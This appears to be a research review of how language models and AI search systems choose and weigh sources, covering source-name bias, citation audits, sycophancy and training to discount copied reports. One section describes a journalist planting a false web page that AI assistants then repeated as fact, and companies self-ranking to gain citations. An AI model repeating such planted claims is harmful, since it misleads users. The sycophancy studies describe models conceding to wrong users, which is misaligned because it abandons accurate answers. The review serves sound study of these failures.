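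Newer models had stronger preferences in both families that the researchers compared. The average magnitude of the score across the 12 main sources rose from 12 points in Qwen2.5-32B to 19 in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 8 in Llama 3.1 8B to 15 in Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick is also much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, which may explain part of the increase between them, but the two Qwen models are about the same size.

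The model often selected a worse result from a favoured source over a better one from a disfavoured source. The researchers compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the model selected only one of the two. It typically selected the worse result 68% of the time when only that result came from a favoured source and the better one came from a disfavoured source, 19% when both sources were neutral, and 2% when the better result came from the favoured source and the worse one from the disfavoured source.

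### How much comes from the name

These preferences could partly reflect differences that the check on requirements missed, such as clearer excerpts. The researchers hid the web addresses and source names, then restored them. Restoring them raised the average score by 5.8 points for favoured sources and lowered it by 5.9 for disfavoured ones, much less than the median scores of +15 and −18. The two sets of figures cover different sources, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the preference probably comes from the content of the results.

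The researchers then showed models two equally suitable results and swapped the source names. In all three kinds of search, all 12 models selected the same text more often when it carried a favoured name, although three of the 36 differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results agree with those from the earlier label swaps on prepared articles and products, and are the best evidence that a source's name affects what search agents select.

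The model had to select one of two equally suitable results, so even a slight preference could decide its choice. Llama 4 Maverick's 64.7 points in product search therefore don't show a strong preference against the disfavoured shops.

A source's name can also be useful evidence when a result leaves out a detail the user needs. In one case, the user wanted a product under $50 and neither excerpt gave a price. The model chose Walmart's result over eBay's because of Walmart's typical prices. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both results, five models selected the favoured source less often, with drops ranging from 28 points for Tulu-3-8B to 3 points for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B still selected the favoured source about 94% of the time, so guesses about price can't explain most of its preference.

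Models may have learned such preferences because some sources do have better results. Among the 20 most frequent sources for each model, those whose results met more requirements on average also had higher preference scores, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78. The researchers tested this explanation by training three small models to choose the better of two products labelled with invented shop names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally suitable. When it had the better product in half of the examples, they chose it about half the time. The shop's name was a reasonable cue when it predicted quality, but a model that can compare the products directly should need it much less.

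### Choosing news articles and Amazon sellers

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* used real articles and offers but supplied the options directly to the models, which removes the search engine's influence. For each news event, a model received three articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story, and had to choose the one that best met journalistic standards.

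A model that mostly picks articles from left-leaning outlets may favour the articles' content or the outlets' names. The researchers compared models' choices when the outlet names were shown, hidden and swapped. Showing the names strengthened most models' tendency to pass over right-leaning articles, and models often selected a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. A test that used only the original names would therefore have overstated how much the models favour left-leaning content.

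The preference for these outlets isn't necessarily a political bias, because the prompt asked about journalistic standards and the experiment didn't hold the outlets' accuracy fixed. The researchers take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. In ten large collections of training text, they found that the number of documents mentioning an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards" didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts and ranked high.

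The Amazon study covered sellers whose names the models had probably never learned. A model chose among sellers of the same item using their prices, delivery times and customer ratings, drawn from 59,375 records of products on sale in France, Germany and the United States. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price, and Mistral Nemo gave more to ratings. Amazon's method for choosing a default seller strongly favoured offers that Amazon sold or shipped, so its choices often differed from the models'.

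The models also followed instructions about what to prioritise. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when asked to focus on price. Customer ratings are a kind of track record, so this setup resembles the experiments in which models receive a source's track record. But a buyer can reasonably accept a less reliable seller for a lower price, so these choices don't show how reliable the model thought each seller was.

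### Which news sites AI search systems cite

Audits of search products cover far more answers but record less about each one. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The citations came from conversations between March and May 2025 on a site where users compare two systems' answers. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets.

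Yang rated the outlets with Lin and colleagues' scores, which Ashkinaze and colleagues also used in their experiment with real news sites. Outlets scoring above 0.5 made up 96.2% of OpenAI's news citations, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's. The threshold is lenient, since Fox News passes with 0.53, and the percentages exclude the roughly one-fifth of news citations that went to outlets without a score. Still, the systems clearly cited few of the worst sites.

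This seems to conflict with the finding that models' updates barely follow reliability, but both can be true. Among the pages that a search engine returns,

odds of high quality among cited pages = odds among returned pages × selection ratio

where the selection ratio is how many times as likely the model is to cite a high-quality page as a low-quality one. OpenAI's 96.2% corresponds to odds of about 25. If 95% of the returned news pages were of high quality, the selection ratio would be only 1.3, so the model would be almost indifferent. If 70% were, the ratio would be 11. Yang had no record of the returned pages, and he notes that the way a system interprets the question, retrieves pages and chooses citations could each contribute to the pattern.

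His other findings have the same problem. Reuters and the Associated Press received 35% of OpenAI's news citations, and right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% of any company's. These results resemble the laboratory preferences for well-known institutions and for left-leaning and centrist outlets. However, a model with no preferences could produce the same figures if its search engine ranked these outlets highly or a licensing agreement made their articles easier to retrieve. In 1,534 comparisons of two answers, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets had a clear effect on which answer users preferred.

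*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the sources that six AI search systems, Google and Bing returned for 55,936 queries. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a page of ordinary search results. Of all the sites returned, 37% appeared only in the AI systems' answers. Although the AI systems cited fewer pages, their sources were no more credible overall than those from Google and Bing.

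The AI systems' sources were also less popular on the whole, although models in controlled experiments tend to favour popular sources. Both findings could be true if the systems retrieve less popular pages and the model then prefers the better-known ones among them. Zhang, Ye and colleagues suggest that these systems often split a question into several narrower searches, which could bring up more specialised sites.

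Results from large American companies' systems may not apply elsewhere. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) includes an audit of an Icelandic service. In 287 answers based on web searches, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Of the references that the researchers could match to a national survey, 57% were to outlets with right-leaning audiences, the opposite of the tendency in Yang's data. The service may have found RÚV's pages but not cited them, or its search tool may never have returned them.

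Citations also don't show what changed a model's answer. A model could take a figure from its training, or from a blog among the search results, and cite Reuters for it. To find out whether a page affected the answer, a researcher would need to remove it from the search results and ask the same question again.

### One invented web page

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether a single false page could change AI assistants' answers. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he published an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT repeated his claims as fact.

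It is fairly clear that the assistants found this claim by searching, because Germain's page was its only source. They should have given it very little weight, since anyone can invent a ranking and put himself first without having won anything. A careful assistant could have reported that one personal website made this claim.

Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the story, but it is unclear whether Claude rejected the article or never retrieved it. The other assistants occasionally noted that the article might be a joke, until Germain added the words "this is not satire". This resembles the experiments in which the label "verified" made false answers more persuasive. But Germain had no comparison article without the new words, so the assistants' answers may have changed for other reasons.

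A journalist at Business Insider then published a page that put herself first in a later contest, but an assistant still named Germain. By then, other blogs and the BBC had mentioned his claim, though the BBC article said it was false. If the assistant counted these mentions as independent support, it made the same mistake as models that trust a repeated table. Another possible explanation is that the search engine ranked Germain's page higher.

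Companies can use the same method to sell products. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product or service of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. The models Wu and colleagues tested also had trouble accounting for speakers' motives in real advertisements. The 44% figure measures how often ChatGPT cited such posts, not whether it recommended the companies because of them.

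According to the Ukrainian news report *AI-чатботи легко обманути* (24tv.ua), Google later changed its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, and may now demote or remove the sites responsible. This could keep some false pages out of search results, but it doesn't help a model judge the pages it still receives. Researchers repeated the trick with other invented facts after the change.

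## Experiments that try to improve updating

Researchers have used prompt instructions and further training to try to improve how models update. Several of these methods mainly make a model less willing to change its answer, so it keeps wrong answers as well as right ones. An October 2026 experiment produced the clearest gain in selectivity by training two small models to discount copied reports, although every prompt stated which reports were copies.

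A model that has only become more stubborn can look more selective. Suppose a model gives in to 80% of users who are right and 60% of users who are wrong. An instruction that cuts these rates to 50% and 28% protects many right answers, but d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes right users from wrong ones, stays at about 0.6. An instruction that cut only the second rate to 28% would raise d′ to 1.4.

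### Instructions about the source

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested four instructions on the 13 models whose updates had barely depended on the reliability of real news sites. They placed each instruction after the site's claim, and in all four they asked the model to write some reasoning before its new answer.

| Instruction | What the model had to do | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Reason before answering | Two measures related to truth |
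| Rate the source | Score the site from 0 to 1, then update significantly, moderately or minimally | Source discernment |
| Bayesian | Treat its first answer as the prior and the site's reliability as the strength of the evidence | Source discernment, but truth discernment fell |
| Defence | Decide whether its first answer was correct, and keep it if so | Correct defence |

Having models rate the source first raised source discernment to about 0.09. This means a site's reliability rank accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks of the updates, even though the instruction asked for larger updates after claims from reliable sites. Models' ratings correlate at only 0.41 with the experts' scores, so even a model that followed its own ratings perfectly would reach only about 0.4. A search system could exceed this limit by looking up each site's expert score and adding it to the prompt.

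The Bayesian instruction made models update too much and give up more of their right answers, probably because it didn't tell them to consider how sure they were of their first answer. A model certain that Africa has 54 countries should hardly move when an excellent site claims 108, but the instruction told it to update significantly. It also told models to update minimally after a claim from an unreliable site, when it would often be better not to update at all. The rating instruction used the same wording about the size of updates, so describing the task as Bayesian updating may itself have suggested to the models that they should change their answers.

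It is less clear whether the other two instructions made models more selective, because they improved scores that a model can also raise by simply keeping its answer. A fairer test would also measure how often models that first answered wrongly still moved towards a true claim.

Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding these instructions to search systems as an easy remedy. That seems reasonable for the rating instruction, which targets the right problem, but the Bayesian instruction could lead to more wrong answers.

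### Restated facts and a rule for weighing them

Zhang and colleagues tried to get three Qwen models to use track records that the models usually recognised but mostly ignored. They added text just before the final question in all 500 of their invented scenarios. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, such as each observer's record and who had copied whom. Another organised the same facts by source. A third added a general rule to the organised facts. The rule was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to count copies as extra support or rely on the order of the text.

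The table shows the history-swap effect, which is how many percentage points more often a model sides with an observer when that observer has the better record.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
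| Organised facts and the rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

In the two larger models, restating the facts added 24.6 and 9.0 points, and the rule added another 39.2 and 47.2. Organising the facts by source did not significantly change this effect. These gains suggest that the models became more selective, because a model that had only become more willing to change its answer, or to favour one of the two options, would not follow whichever observer had the better record.

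The smallest model did not use the track records in any version, although it could name the better observer in about 86% of cases. The rule did increase the effect of an independent record on its choices, from 36 points with the organised facts alone to 58 points.

The irrelevant text alone cut the effect of text order from 42 to 16 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 27 to 12 in Qwen3.6-27B. Without testing it separately, the researchers would have credited the restated facts with the whole improvement. In Qwen3.5-9B, the same kind of text increased the effect of order from 17 to 35 points.

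The additions also made Qwen3.5-27B worse at ignoring repeated reports. Originally, repeating a report changed its choices by only 1 point, close to the correct value of zero. After the researchers restated the facts, repetition moved its choices 26 points in the opposite direction from an independent record. With the rule, repetition still moved them 17 points in that direction.

The scenarios have no single right answer, so it is also uncertain how much the models' judgements improved. When a trusted record settled the question, the models were 100% accurate both with and without the added text. The rule also names the cues that the experiment measures, so it may not help with something it leaves out, such as a speaker's motives.

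### Asking for checkable evidence

Basta and colleagues wrote an instruction for models on how to respond when a user disagrees. Models were to treat insistence, claimed expertise and other people's opinions only as reasons to recheck their answer. They were to change the answer only if the recheck or a specific argument supported the change, and to ask for reasons if the user gave none. The researchers tested the instruction on GPT-6 Luna, Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 3 3B, and compared it with a plain prompt and a short warning not to simply agree with the user.

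Only Llama improved at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, and the effect on its readiness to concede was much larger. When users claimed authority, Llama gave in to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted corrections from right users only 38% of the time, down from 99%. These rates imply that d′, which measures discrimination, rose from about 0.4 to 0.9, while c, the reluctance to concede, rose from −2.1 to 0.8. The earlier d′ is unreliable because Llama had conceded to almost everyone, so part of the improvement may come from d′ being more reliable at less extreme rates. Compared with the short warning, the instruction clearly improved Llama's discrimination only when users cited a textbook.

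At these rates, the instruction leaves Llama with more right answers as long as fewer than about 59% of the users who contradict the model are right. If experts are checking its work, Llama would do better without the instruction.

GPT-6 Luna also conceded less often, whether users were right or wrong. It did not get better at telling right users from wrong ones, and when users simply disagreed, its d′ fell by 0.37. Ministral's concessions barely changed.

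However, the test probably understates what the instruction can do. No message in the experiment contained an argument or a fact that the model could check, and the simulated user did not answer when a model asked for reasons. Models that followed the instruction therefore had good reason to keep their answers unless they found an error themselves. In a real conversation, a user who is right can often explain why, and the model is instructed to work through such an explanation. An experiment could test this part of the instruction by having right users give sound arguments and wrong users give flawed ones.

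### When less sycophancy means less correction

Measures against sycophancy can also make models ignore better sources. Shapira and colleagues gave two system prompts against sycophancy to four commercial and two open-weight models. In the open-weight models, they also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. They measured how often the models adopted the same suggestion when it came from the user, an expert, a textbook or a tool.

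The prompts mentioned only the user, so taken literally, they gave models no new reason to doubt a textbook. Yet models deferred less to both users and good sources, and the measures that most reduced deference to users tended to be the ones that most reduced deference to good sources. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones. Half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, so some of the lost deference would have been useful.

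These correlations don't show that the models failed to become more selective, because they don't measure how much more one kind of deference fell than the other. Suppose three prompts reduce deference to users by 10, 20 and 40 points, and deference to good sources by 2, 4 and 8 points. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the third prompt reduces deference to users far more than deference to good sources.

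Reasoning before answering may involve a similar trade-off. According to Basta and colleagues, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning and reflection reduced harmful changes only by also blocking valid corrections. This is another reason for caution about the improvement Ashkinaze and colleagues found with step-by-step reasoning.

Training can target both errors at once by including examples in which a model should resist persuasion and examples in which it should accept it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025) take this approach in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Basta and colleagues object that such work reports separately how often a model concedes when it should and when it shouldn't, although a model can lower both rates by conceding less. This is mostly a criticism of how researchers present the results,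 because anyone with both rates from comparable conversations can calculate d′.

### Training on the answers of an ideal reasoner

Developers can also train a model on the answers an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give, a method called Bayesian teaching. Huang and colleagues cite *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the method can improve models' reasoning about probabilities.

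Suppose the evidence makes it 85% likely that a valve is open, but the valve is closed. Training on the outcome would push the model towards "closed", although "85% open" was the best possible answer. Over enough examples, training on outcomes should still lead the model to 85%, because 85% of such valves will be open. Training on the Bayesian answer gives the model the right probability in every example, so it should need fewer examples.

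In Huang and colleagues' own experiment, this method did not teach a model to ignore copied reports. They trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, each with about 4 billion parameters, on exact Bayesian probabilities for prompts that contained reports from various sources. On new prompts of the same kinds, Qwen3-4B's answers were typically within about 2 percentage points of the correct probabilities. But none of the training prompts contained a copied report. When the researchers added eight copies of an existing report, which provided no new evidence, the model's log-odds still changed by an average of 1.0, enough to move a belief from 50% to 73%.

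### Teaching models to discount copies

*Whose Facts Win?* found that repeating a social media user's table could reverse models' preference for a government agency. To counter this, the researchers trained models to give matching answers to prompts with and without the repetition. The training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, and the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences between sources, even for types of source not in the training examples.

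The trained models therefore still responded to sources. But keeping a preference is only useful if it was about the right size, and some of these models treated agencies and social media users almost alike before training. The two percentages also don't show whether the trained models would still respond properly when a second, independent user reports the same fact.

Huang and colleagues trained models to handle both cases, using pairs of prompts that differ only in where a report came from. The following pair adapts one of their prompts, which asks whether a valve is open. The prior probability that it is open is 65%. Ava has been right in 8 of 10 earlier measurements and Ben in 5 of 6, so the formula for track records gives each an expected reliability of 75%. Ava checks the valve and reports that it is open, which multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability to 85%. Ben then reports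 that it is open too.

| How Ben arrived at his report | Correct probability that the valve is open |
|---|---|
| He read Ava's report and made no measurement | 85% |
| He checked the valve without seeing any other report | 94% |

The training works as follows:

1. The researchers generate 4,000 scenarios. For each scenario, they write 13 versions of the prompt with different combinations of copies and new measurements.
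2. For seven versions without copies, they train the model on the correct probability, as in Bayesian teaching.
3. They compare the model's answers across versions. If a version adds only copies or irrelevant reports, training penalises any change in the log-odds.
4. If a version adds a new measurement after some copies or after another measurement, training penalises any difference between the model's update and the correct one.
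5. If two versions contain the same reports in a different order, training penalises any difference between the answers.

The total penalty that training tries to reduce is

total = error on the seven targets + 4 × effect of copies + 2 × error in updates + effect of order

The researchers compared this method with training on the seven targets alone. They measured the error in log-odds when new evidence arrived after copies or other measurements, and the drift after eight copies. Each copy quoted the probability the model had just given.

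| Model | Update error: targets only | Update error: full training | Drift: targets only | Drift: full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.75 | 0.41 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

The update error fell by 41% in Qwen3-4B and 44% in Phi-4-mini, and the drift fell by 91% and 89%. When a new measurement followed a single earlier one, the models were about as accurate as before, so they hadn't reduced their drift by ignoring every later report. When Ben's report changes from a copy to a new measurement, the log-odds should rise by 1.10. In pairs like this one, models trained only on the targets made 3% to 7% of the correct change, so they treated a copy almost like a measurement. Fully trained models made 77% to 78% of the correct change.

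The comparison may overstate the new method's benefit, because the models trained only on the targets never saw a copy during training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups saw different prompts. Part of the improvement, perhaps most of it, could come from simply seeing copies rather than from comparing answers across versions. Training another group on the correct probability for all 13 versions would separate the two explanations. The percentages also measure the gain over models that had already received some training, not over the original models.

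### Results outside the training examples

Huang and colleagues tested the trained models on five kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. The table gives the update error for Qwen3-4B, and Phi-4-mini's results were similar.

| What was new in the prompts | Targets only | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and names | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Longer chains of copies | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Other patterns of copying | 0.63 | 0.05 |
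| Wording of the reports | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Priors and track records | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The models clearly generalized beyond the training prompts, but they did poorly with new priors and track records. One likely reason is that every source in the training examples had between 4 and 9 right measurements and only 1 to 3 wrong ones, so its expected reliability was always between 56% and 83%. Four of the twelve new track records were from sources that were wrong more often than right, such as one with 4 right and 10 wrong. A report from such a source should lower belief in what it claims, which no training example had shown. Other small models, which had no special training, also failed to lower their belief when Guo and colleagues described a source as usually wrong.

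The researchers also simulated a feedback loop between a model and its readers. The model gave an answer, simulated people repeated it, and their reports became part of the model's next prompt. The more confident the model was, the more often people repeated its answer. After three rounds without new evidence, the Qwen3-4B models trained only on the targets had drifted by an average of 1.3, and those with the full training by 0.4. Real people might repeat a model's claims in a different pattern or add their own opinions.

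These tests all used generated yes-or-no questions, and the researchers measured the models' beliefs from the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" instead of from written answers. The prompts always stated correctly whether a report was a copy or a new measurement. Websites often leave this out, and a model trained to trust such statements may be easier to fool with a false one. Huang and colleagues did not test missing or false statements, but they note that a model that mistakes a copy for a new measurement counts the same evidence twice, while a model that makes the opposite mistake ignores new evidence.
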